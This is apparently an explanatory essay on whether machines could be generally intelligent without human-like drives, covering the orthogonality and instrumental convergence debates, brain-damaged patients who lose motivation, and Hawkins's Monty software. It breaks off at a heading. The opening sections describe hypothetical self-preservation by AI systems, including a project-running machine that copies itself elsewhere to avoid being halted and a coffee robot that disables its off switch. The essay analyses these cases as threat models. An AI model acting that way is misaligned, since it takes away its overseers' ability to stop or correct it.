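# General Intelligence Without Human-Like Motivations in Brain-Inspired and Other Architectures

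## What it would mean to be intelligent without human-like motivations

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated fields, including unfamiliar ones. People have this ability, and they also share drives such as hunger, fear of injury, affection for others and concern about status. Human-like motivations are these drives and the goals that develop from them. AI researchers, neuroscientists and philosophers have not settled whether a machine could have general intelligence without such motivations, or whether the answer depends on how closely the machine's design follows the brain.

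Human motivations come from an evolutionary history that machines lack. An organism has to keep taking in food and energy or it dies. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains that natural selection has left animals with internal shortcuts for staying alive. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. An intelligent alien would have evolved too, so according to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury and offspring, or about its reputation if it lived in groups. The paper points out that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

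"Without human-like motivations" can mean at least three things. A system might have no goals at all. It might have goals, but none that people would recognise as their own. Or it might lack human drives but still show much of the behaviour they produce, as a means to some other end.

Suppose a company wants a better solar cell and gives the job to a machine. One kind of machine only answers questions. An engineer describes a stack of materials and asks how much sunlight it would convert and how long it would last outdoors. The machine returns probabilities and stops, without planning towards any goal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is working on a similar design, which would have no goals of its own, according to Fortune (2026).

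Another kind of machine runs the whole project. Its one goal is to produce a solar cell that reaches a certain efficiency and survives 25 years on a roof. It picks experiments, orders chemicals and books laboratory time. It has nothing like hunger or pride. Suppose the laboratory manager intends to give its computers to another team in June. The project can't produce the cell if it is halted, so plans that keep the computers running rank above plans that don't. The machine may lobby for its budget, stockpile parts and store a copy of itself elsewhere. Nobody built ambition or a fear of death into it, but its behavior would look like both to a visitor.

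The project-running machine plainly has a goal, so it does not lack human-like motivations in the strictest sense, which excludes goals of any kind. It clearly does lack them if the test is whether its goals resemble ours. Even then, leaving out the human drives may not remove the human behaviour.

### Drives, goals and how machines learn

A drive is a source of reward or discomfort that exists before any learning. Hunger is a clear example, since newborns cry for milk without being taught to. Curiosity can also be a drive, and engineers can build a version of it by rewarding a program for reaching situations it predicted badly.

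A goal is a state of the world that a system plans to bring about, whether the goal is built in or learned. Hunger, which is built in, may lead a person to form a learned goal, such as reaching the bakery before it closes. Philosophers call a goal final if the agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it only because it helps achieve something else, as catching the bus helps the person reach the bakery.

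A reward function is the rule that scores what a learning system does, and training pushes the system to score well on it. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the rule might be one point per gram of dust. A system can score well on a rule without having that rule as its goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent developed the goal of collecting keys, and in places with plenty of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests.

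In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial, and reward strengthens some actions and weakens others. A program new to a video game presses buttons more or less at random at first, then more often repeats the presses that tend to come before a rise in the score. In self-supervised learning, a system learns without reward by predicting one part of the data from another. A network can learn a great deal about a language by guessing the missing words in billions of sentences and adjusting its internal settings after each error.

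A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen, including the results of actions. A kitchen robot with a good world model predicts that a cup pushed off the table will fall. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, listed world models among the main things machines still needed. LeCun (2024) gave the example of learning intuitive physics from video.

A world model predicts outcomes, but a system also needs a way to rank them before it can choose an action. The model makes the same prediction about a falling cup whether the cup's owner would be upset or delighted. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) called the part that ranks outcomes the objective, described it as a measure of the agent's "happiness", and proposed making some of it fixed and some of it trainable. The fixed part serves the same role as an animal's drives. Much of the disagreement about motivation concerns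 this split between predicting and ranking. A goal-free machine would predict outcomes without ranking them for itself, whereas a machine with alien goals would also rank them, but in a way that no human shares.

### Can any intelligence serve any goal?

The best-known argument that intelligence does not require human goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonality" refers to treating intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to compute more digits of pi. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with a human set of values.

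He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, so skill at searching doesn't determine the goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing can exist in some environment or other. The weak version is enough to show that general intelligence does not logically require hunger or pride, but it does not predict which goals a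 particular design and course of training will produce. Because the thesis is about agents with final goals, it also does not establish that a machine could be generally intelligent without any.

The main philosophical objection concerns the meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. A chess computer can get stronger indefinitely without considering whether chess matters. But a person raised to count sand could wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon argue that if general intelligence includes everything the human intellect can do, it includes reflecting on goals and revising them. It is then not obvious that a very intelligent mind could keep any given goal.

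The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that reflecting on goals requires a standard for judging them. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it could only judge which goal is better by the number of paperclips that would result. It would therefore nearly always keep its original goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, does find exceptions, such as when a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal, but the first machine would still be deciding by the number of paperclips.

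Häggström argues that reflection would lead every intelligent machine to decent goals only if an objectively correct morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström admits that if they all held, his own argument would be partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Bostrom suggests that reflection might also fail because a machine could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

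This seems a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence to produce goodness automatically. It is less convincing as a description of minds without a single, clear final goal, and human minds may well be like that. Heylighen points out that in any real situation, an action has endless possible consequences, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem. People cope because their many evolved and learned preferences rule out most options before they consider them. Heylighen argues that a mind that kept its knowledge separate from its values would be overwhelmed by possibilities, so the idea of a flexible intelligence serving one rigid goal is incoherent.

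Heylighen makes a fair case that intelligence needs some sense of what is relevant, but it doesn't follow that this sense must come from human drives. A solar-cell machine could learn from past experiments which materials are worth trying, and that would greatly narrow its search. His own example of a system that escapes the frame problem is the language model, a network trained to predict text. He holds that language models absorb human values from their training text but have no drives of their own.

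### Why a coffee robot might resist being switched off

A machine with goals very unlike ours may still behave in familiar ways. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, avoid harm and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. He called the tendencies drives, but they are instrumental goals, which the system adopts because it works out that they help it achieve its other goals. Bostrom disliked the word "drives" for that reason. He remarked that we wouldn't say the average person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although doing so serves nearly everything else that person wants.

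Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the standard example. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the most familiar illustration of this idea in his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee cannot do so if somebody switches it off. It therefore has reason to disable its off switch, or even to act against anyone who might interfere, although nobody gave it a fear of death.

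Russell later defended the point in a public argument with LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee, a human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is *p*. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button for any *p* above zero.

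LeCun answered that only a foolish designer would write such an objective. If the designer adds a penalty *c* for pressing the button, the expected reward for pressing falls to 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. He also noted that the robot's interest in survival ends once the coffee arrives, and he thought instrumental goals influence behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Russell thought this missed the point, because leaving out a survival instinct does not help if the dangerous behaviour never depended on one.

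To some extent they were answering different questions. LeCun is right that machines need not have human drives and that a well-chosen penalty fixes the toy problem. Russell worries that somebody has to think of every such penalty beforehand. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, which he took as a sign that people correct bad objectives, but Russell took the same case as proof that capable people install bad objectives in powerful systems. Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people value, so that a human reaching for the off switch gives it evidence that it is about to do something unwelcome.

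Thorstad, a philosopher, objects to an earlier step in the argument. An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with a goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that does seek power may not seek much of it. Thorstad extends this criticism to the mathematical theorems on power-seeking. His objection weakens predictions of catastrophe more than it weakens the coffee robot example, because that robot is defined as having only one goal. How closely a real machine resembles the robot depends on what other motivations its designers and training give it.

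### What counts as brain-inspired

The label "brain-inspired" covers everything from copying a brain cell by cell to borrowing one principle from it. The closest copy is whole-brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Bostrom expects that it might inherit the motivations of the person copied, provided the copying did not corrupt them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a machine that keeps the brain's division between a part that learns and a part that supplies drives, but with drives chosen by its engineers. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned neuroscientist, would reproduce only the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which he compares to a map. LeCun's proposed architecture follows the brain more loosely, with separate modules for prediction and for discomfort. Machines with artificial hunger borrow little beyond the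 idea of a need that rises and falls. Reward-trained agents learn by trial and error, as animals do. Language models share little with a brain beyond simplified artificial neurons, though they could also pick up human motives from the human writing they learn from. Bengio's design is the least brain-like and is modeled on scientific reasoning. Brain injuries and illnesses also provide evidence, because some have reduced patients' motivation or emotion but left much of their intelligence intact.

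## Patients who keep their intelligence but lose motivation or emotion

People with auto-activation deficit, a rare neurological condition, stop acting and thinking on their own initiative but can still do both when asked. It usually follows damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who developed the condition after toxic brain damage. CT scans showed lesions mainly in the globus pallidus, the main output structure of the basal ganglia. The patients moved almost normally and had normal intellectual capacities.

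Laplane and Dubois (2001) wrote in *Auto-Activation Deficit* that outside stimulation can temporarily reverse the deficit completely. Baars (2002) retells some of their cases in *Empty mind*. After a wasp stung him, a businessman did almost nothing all day and took no interest in anybody, but he could play high-level bridge when others got him started. Another man spent 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to move.

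Many patients say their minds are empty when nobody is talking to them. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, 2013) describes 13 patients. Six said their minds were completely blank while awake, and one said partially blank. When woken from REM sleep, four of the 13 (31%) reported dreams, compared with 92% of healthy people. Two of those four had blank minds while awake. The dreams were short and unemotional, but they suggest that these patients' brains can still produce some thoughts without another person prompting them.

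*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) gives fuller test results for two men with small strokes in the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. (Athymhormia is an older French name for the syndrome.) One, a retired police officer of 64, made no plans and never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. The other was a professor of 60 who used to start work at three in the morning. He could still do some of his teaching as a routine, but in seven years of appointments he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He told the neurologist he had no appetite and ate only "by principle".

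The professor's memory, concentration and general intellectual level were fine. He did badly on only one test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The patient has to guess a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or by shape, and later notice when it changes. The examiner says only whether each card is in the right place. After 50 attempts the professor had not found the first rule. The police officer was moderately impaired on the same test and on another that involves suppressing a habitual response.

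This exception matters because card sorting is much closer than most intelligence tests to solving an unfamiliar problem in real life. Most tests present a clear problem with a known kind of answer, while card sorting requires a person to think of possibilities and learn from the results. So the professor kept much of his intelligence, but perhaps not all of the abilities most relevant to whether a machine could have general intelligence without human-like motivations.

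Habib describes a 58-year-old salesman who had small strokes on both sides of the thalamus, a relay station between the basal ganglia and the cortex. His memory and abstract reasoning were poor at first and recovered over 12 months, but his motivation did not improve. The strokes may have caused two separate problems, and the case is good evidence that people can regain these abilities without regaining motivation. But De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, report a stroke patient who lost initiative, had trouble with planning and control, and made up false memories. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that problems with planning and control often accompany the syndrome, although some patients have no cognitive problems, so the well-known cases without such problems are not typical.

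### Sweating over money but not working for it

A patient who does nothing might no longer care about rewards, or might still care but not act on it. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities, which compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease.

In one task, the researchers told the patients how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, the patients could win different sums of money, and how much they won depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and roughly indicates emotional response. The patients with auto-activation deficit and those with Parkinson's disease followed instructions equally well, and their skin conductance responded similarly to the money. However, only the Parkinson's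 patients squeezed harder for large sums than for small ones.

Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected action from the evaluation of rewards. The comparison with Parkinson's patients is a weakness because many people with the disease are apathetic themselves. Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007) provide a separate baseline in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, where healthy people squeezed harder for more money even when they couldn't report how much was at stake.

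If Schmidt and colleagues are right, these patients still have drives, because some part of the brain still registers that more money is better. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* similarly reports that patients feel hunger and pain but don't act on them. Mr. M, whose brain tumour was pressing on his basal ganglia, dived into his swimming pool and stopped swimming. He knew he was drowning and that a few strong kicks would save him, but he only kicked when he saw his daughter diving in to rescue him. The professor's lack of appetite doesn't fit this account very well, so patients may differ in how much they still feel.

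Mr. M could predict what would happen to him, but he lacked enough motivation towards one outcome over the other to move his legs. Russell's coffee robot, by contrast, has no fear of death but does have a reason to stay switched on. The two cases suggest that knowing how to survive doesn't produce self-preservation unless something makes survival matter in choosing what to do.

### Normal IQ and ruinous decisions

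The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied a different kind of patient, with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This is the lower middle part of the front of the brain, and it overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, the area just above the eyes. Damasio and Paul Eslinger described the best-known case, an accountant called EVR, in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985). Surgeons had removed a tumour and the damaged tissue around it. EVR still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he put his savings into a business that others had warned him about, went bankrupt, lost a series of jobs and divorced twice.

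EVR could also take hours to choose a restaurant. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes a patient with similar damage who spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two appointment dates. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient accepted it at once. Such indecision closely resembles the frame problem Heylighen describes, in which there are endless possible consequences to consider.

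Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose someone lends money to a charming acquaintance and loses it. The loss brings on an unpleasant bodily state, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps store a link between that kind of situation and that state. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the brain recreates some of that state, or simulates it, and the person feels uneasy. The feeling steers them away from the loan before they have worked through every argument. Patients like EVR can still work through the arguments, but on this theory they no longer feel the unease.

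*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced the Iowa Gambling Task to test such patients. A player gets $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks until the experimenter stops the game after 100 cards. Every card wins some money, and some also carry a fine. Nobody tells the player how the decks work.

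| Deck | Win per card | Fines in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | $250 gain |

Healthy players try all the decks and gradually move to C and D. The patients kept going back to the bad decks, A and B. In 1997, the same group measured skin conductance during the game and periodically asked players what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to choose from them, before they could explain why. The patients never began to sweat in anticipation. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

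Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this result in 2004, in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. They asked healthy players more detailed questions, including how much they expected each deck to return on average. Players who favoured the good decks could nearly always say that those decks were better. This conscious knowledge was enough to explain their choices, so there was no need to assume that an unconscious bodily signal had guided them before they knew which decks were better.

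Maia and McClelland had another explanation for the patients' choices. Decks A and B look best at the start, because the wins are larger and the heavy fines come later. A patient who has trouble giving up a first preference would do badly whether or not he had gut feelings. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this idea in 2005 by rearranging the cards so the bad decks no longer began with an advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people.

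Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their hypothesis never required the signals to be unconscious. They thought the important patients were those who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. That is a fair defense of the hypothesis, but the rearranged decks still cast serious doubt on the task as a test of missing feelings. People with high spinal cord injuries, who get much less feedback from their bodies, have also played the game normally. Damasio can answer that the brain simulates the bodily state, though this makes the theory hard to refute.

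Whichever explanation is right, these patients are poor evidence that intelligence works well without emotion. Damasio's explanation is that they make bad choices because they lack a kind of feeling. Maia and McClelland suggest instead that they have trouble learning that a good option has turned bad, and a general problem-solver needs that kind of learning too. Cohen (1999) noted that people with orbitofrontal damage may be rationally aware of likely bad outcomes but insensitive to them, and that standard tests may find nothing wrong.

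Such damage does not reduce motivation in every patient. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, Manohar and Husain (2016) tested how much the offer of a reward sped up the eye movements of 19 patients. The effect was weaker on average than in healthy people, but unusually strong in some patients. *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder and Ventromedial Frontal Lesions* reports on 16 people who had had frontal brain surgery for severe obsessions and whose intellect was largely intact. Of the 11 with lesions in the ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia involved in reward, eight had become dependent on a substance since the operation. The study can't prove that the lesions caused the dependence, but these eight people clearly still wanted things after losing part of a reward circuit.

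### Fear and feelings for other people

A woman known in research as SM has a rare genetic disease that destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala is a small structure important for detecting and reacting to threats. For a 2011 study, *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, Justin Feinstein, Damasio and colleagues tried to frighten her by taking her to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house and showing her horror films. None of it frightened her. She had told them that she hated snakes, but in the shop she held one and repeatedly asked to touch the dangerous ones. A man had once held a knife to her throat in a park, and she walked through the same park the next day.

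SM's intelligence is in the normal range, and she has raised children. So an ordinary fear of external threats doesn't seem to be necessary for normal human intelligence, although she is clearly worse than most people at keeping out of danger. She still has drives. She is curious and sociable, and enjoyed the haunted house. She can even feel fear. Feinstein and colleagues found in 2013 that she panicked when she breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide.

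Psychopathy is a better test of whether general intelligence depends on social feelings. People with this personality disorder show little guilt or empathy, and their emotions towards other people tend to be shallow. Many show signs of it in childhood, so they have grown up without the full set of human attachments. Studies that pool the results of many others have found almost no relationship between psychopathy and measured intelligence. If general intelligence depended heavily on affection or guilt, people with psychopathy ought to score much lower.

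Some people with psychopathy learn less well from punishment than other people, particularly when they are also pursuing a reward. They still want things, commonly money, excitement and dominance over others, which are very human motives. Psychopathy suggests that a mind can become intelligent without much concern for others, but it can't show that a mind would do so without wanting anything for itself.

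### Using intelligence and acquiring it

Most of the patients with brain damage grew up with their drives intact and lost motivation or emotion later. The professor had been starting his days at 3 a.m. for decades before his strokes. The businessman presumably learned bridge because he enjoyed it or liked winning. Their cases show how much an educated brain can do with little motivation of its own, but they are much weaker evidence about how a brain becomes educated.

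A study of one patient comes closer to answering that. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had small strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of the brain. He had been outgoing, but after the strokes he lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. His IQ was normal. He played a game in which a light turned red, amber and then green, and the sooner he moved his eyes to a target after green, the more money he won. Moving before green cost him 10 pence. An eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to prepare, so he could win the larger sums only by predicting when the light would turn green.

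Healthy players learned to gamble over the first session, raising their share of early movements from about 31% to 45%, while KD's stayed at 7 or 8%. An hour after he took a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, his share rose from 14% to 43% over the session. The improvement largely disappeared when he stopped treatment for four weeks. He later took a different drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, won more per trial than the average healthy player, and found a job.

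Because KD's gains faded without the drug, Adam and colleagues suspect that dopamine also made him more willing to put in effort, so they don't conclude that he couldn't learn without reward. KD is also only one patient, and he knew when he was taking medication. Still, his normal IQ score didn't predict that he would fail to improve at a simple new game played for money.

Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues reported in 1999 on two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence scores but behaved very badly towards other people. People who suffer such damage as adults can usually still explain social and moral rules. These two did so poorly, which suggests that they had never properly learned the rules. The lack of emotional signals in childhood seems to have impaired this kind of learning and left the rest mostly intact. But they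 too had hunger, pleasure and other drives while growing up.

The test scores are also hard to interpret because the examiner does part of what motivation normally does, by giving the patient a goal, saying what will count as success and keeping the session moving. Scientific American notes that patients with auto-activation deficit pass intelligence tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. This help matters even when the task is purely mental, because human thought takes effort. *Anything You Can Do, You Can Do Better* describes evidence that the ventral striatum helps turn the prospect of a reward into both mental and physical effort.

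A computer program runs when somebody calls it, so it doesn't need motivation to start. The patients are therefore a fairly encouraging precedent for the solar-cell machine that only answers questions, but a poor one for the machine that runs the whole project, which has to identify the next task without being prompted. An engineer could give that machine a schedule or a goal, and neither has to resemble a human drive such as hunger. Damasio, by contrast, has proposed building machines with needs of their own.

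Recent research also gives little reason to think that motivation is a single part a designer could leave out. *Apathy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Totuk and Şahin, 2025) reviews apathy as a syndrome with several subtypes. In one subtype, according to *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (Levy and Dubois, 2006), people do little because they have trouble planning, so the problem is partly in their thinking. *Consensus across limbic areas predicts motivational disengagement* (Burk and Averbeck, 2026) found a signal shared across several emotion-related brain areas that predicted when animals would disengage from a task, even after accounting for the reward they expected.

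The closest machine equivalent of these patients would be a system that learned with drives and then had them disconnected. Such a system could be useful because engineers can copy a trained network without repeating its training. But if brain-like learning requires drives, the original system would still need them during training. Byrnes's model of a brain-like learner depends on whether learning requires drives, and these patients' cases can't show whether it does, because they lost their motivation as adults, after decades of learning.

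## Jeff Hawkins's proposal to build the cortex and leave out the drives

Jeff Hawkins thinks engineers can get general intelligence by copying the part of the brain that models the world and leaving out the parts that supply drives. He designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and later co-founded the company Numenta to study the neocortex, a sheet of tissue about 2.5 millimetres thick and, when flattened, about the size of a large dinner napkin. His argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) runs as follows:

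1. The neocortex learns a model of the world. Hawkins calls it "the organ of intelligence" and credits it with almost everything people regard as intelligent, including language, mathematics and engineering.
2. Older parts of the brain supply the drives, such as hunger and fear.
3. A model wants nothing. People can use a map for good or bad purposes, but "a map has no motivations on its own", and Hawkins thinks the same is true of the neocortex.
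4. A machine built on the neocortex alone would therefore have only the motivations its designers added. We designers, he writes, "have to go out of our way to design in motivations".

Hawkins gave much the same answer when the podcaster Sam Harris pressed him about the dangers. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, he agreed that intelligent machines carry risks but denied that they threaten humanity's existence, because they would have only the neocortex and not the older parts of the brain that produce the fear of death and the desire for food and sex.

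Hawkins's argument depends on the comparison with a map. But the neocortex has to make its own map rather than use one that somebody else drew, and Hawkins believes it does so through movement. A machine that copied the neocortex would need some way to choose its movements, and it isn't obvious that it could do this without goals.

### Thousands of models in one brain

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, he used the example of a water bottle. Nobody is born knowing about bottles, but someone who has handled a few can predict that the cap on a new one will click, turn and come off. If the cap turned the wrong way, they would be surprised and correct their model. Hawkins says people learn most things by acting and seeing what happens. To learn the layout of a house, they walk from room to room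 and open the doors.

His theory is about how the neocortex stores such models. The neocortex contains about 150,000 cortical columns, which he compares to grains of rice standing side by side. Each has about 100,000 neurons, according to the project's answer to a forum question, *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?* The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that columns look much alike across the neocortex and proposed that they all do the same basic job. Neuroscientists still dispute whether the cortex runs a single algorithm. Hawkins thinks every column learns models of whole objects, even columns in the first visual area, which many accounts of vision describe as detectors of simple features such as edges.

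A column does this with a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. Suppose a fingertip touches the rim of a mug. The column for that patch of skin stores "thin curved edge" at one location in the mug's coordinates. As the finger slides down, the column uses the movement to work out the finger's new location and stores the sensation there. After enough touches, the column has a three-dimensional model of the mug, although the patch of skin never touched more than a small part at once.

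The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* argues that if a cortical column can predict the next sensation for any movement, it must contain something like a model of the whole object. What a finger will feel next depends on which way it moves, so a column can't predict well without taking movement into account. The project admits that it doesn't know exactly what objects the columns in the first visual area would model.

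Hawkins proposes that thousands of columns, each with its own model of the mug, vote through long-range connections to settle on what the hand is holding. He thinks people are aware only of the result. This would explain why a bottle on the table seems to stay still even though their eyes jump about three times a second and send the brain new input each time.

### How Monty recognises a mug

The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and is now a non-profit, has turned the theory into software called Monty, after Mountcastle. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) describe its three main parts in *The Thousand Brains Project*. A sensor module reads a small patch of the world, such as a zoomed-in camera image, and reports the patch's location, the surface's orientation and curvature, and features such as colour. A learning module plays the role of a cortical column and stores these reports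 as points in an object's reference frame. A motor system moves the sensor. The parts exchange messages in one format, so engineers can add a touch sensor or another learning module without redesigning the rest.

To recognise an object, a learning module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one combines an object, a rotation and a location on that object, for example "the sensor is on the side of a mug lying on its handle". When the sensor moves, the module calculates where it would now be under each hypothesis and compares the new reading with what the model has stored near that spot. It then changes the score for the hypothesis:

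change in score = match of shape (−1 to 1) + match of features such as colour (0 to 1)

If the model has no stored point near the predicted location, the hypothesis's score falls by one. A wrong colour never lowers a score, so a module that has learned a red mug can still recognise a blue one. The module stops when one hypothesis scores far enough above the others, or when it reaches its step limit.

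Several learning modules can identify an object sooner by voting. If one module's sensor is on the rim of a mug and another's is on the handle, the first module sends the second a list of possible objects and where the second sensor should be on each, given the distance between the sensors. A hypothesis gains support only if both the object and the location match.

Monty has several ways to choose its next movement. In the simplest, an eye-like sensor moves at random and reverses when it slips off the object. In another, a finger-like sensor moves along the surface and follows curved parts such as rims. Neither method uses what Monty has learned about objects.

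The third method does, and the project calls it the hypothesis-testing policy. Suppose the leading hypothesis is a mug and the runner-up is a can of soup. The learning module lays one model over the other, in the positions it currently thinks most likely. For every point *x* on the mug, it finds the distance *d*(*x*) to the nearest point on the can:

*d*(*x*) = the smallest value of |*x* − *y*| over all points *y* on the can

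It then picks the *x* with the largest *d*(*x*). Points on the mug's wall lie close to the wall of the can, but the handle sticks out, so the module picks a point on the handle. It sends that location to the motor system as a "goal state", and the motor system moves the sensor there. If the sensor detects a handle, the can becomes a much less likely match than the mug. When several modules propose goal states, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence.

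### Tests on 77 household objects

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects, including mugs, cutlery and boxes. During training they showed it each object in 14 rotations and supplied the correct name and rotation. They then made the test progressively harder.

| Test | Objects named correctly | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
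| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noise, and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

A random guess would be right 1.3% of the time. The all-blue test is the most impressive result because many of the objects have similar shapes and Monty had never encountered them in that colour. It supports the claim that Monty learns the structure of objects rather than relying mainly on surface appearance.

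Monty also learned from very little data. After one view of each object, it named about half correctly. A vision transformer, a common type of image-recognition network, named about 30% correctly after going through the same views many times. When learning the objects one at a time, Monty remembered the earlier ones, while the transformer largely forgot them.

Another transformer matched Monty's accuracy at naming objects, but only because it had already trained on 14 million images. Leadholm and colleagues estimate that its training took about 528 million times as much computation as Monty's. That comparison somewhat overstates Monty's advantage, because most of the computation went into general training that engineers could reuse for thousands of other kinds of image. Monty's memory also grows with each object it learns, as does the computation it needs to recognise one.

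These tests are very far from general intelligence. Each object sat still and alone in an empty simulated space. Monty couldn't pick anything up or change anything, and it learned from labelled examples, although its designers want it to learn without them eventually. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* acknowledges that the theory so far explains only how a system learns static structure, so the theory has to be extended to cover even a stapler that opens and closes. Clay and colleagues list language, abstract concepts and an understanding of other minds among the abilities they want later versions to have.

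Work has continued since those tests. In December 2025, the Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* covered models of objects made from parts, a robot hackathon, ultrasound and early work on planning actions. In *2026 and Beyond*, Hawkins's aims for 2026 were a larger community, a platform for developers and more capabilities. In the team's *Meet Monty 2026* session, abstract thought came up only as a question about future extensions. The project doesn't seem to have published newer test scores by October 2026.

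*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026), an outside paper sympathetic to the theory, argues that Monty discards the order in which sensations arrive, although the theory treats order as fundamental. For example, a person who traces a mug's handle from left to right learns partly from the sequence. The paper proposes a way to keep the order, with about 450 lines of code and three predictions about when it should help.

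The project argues that conventional neural networks can't learn good enough models of the world, and its FAQ mentions their difficulty with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. That example is out of date, because language models trained to reason step by step have scored highly on the first version of the puzzles, beginning with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. Copying the neocortex may still be a good way to learn from a few examples, but it is not the only way to solve unfamiliar puzzles.

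### Monty's small goals

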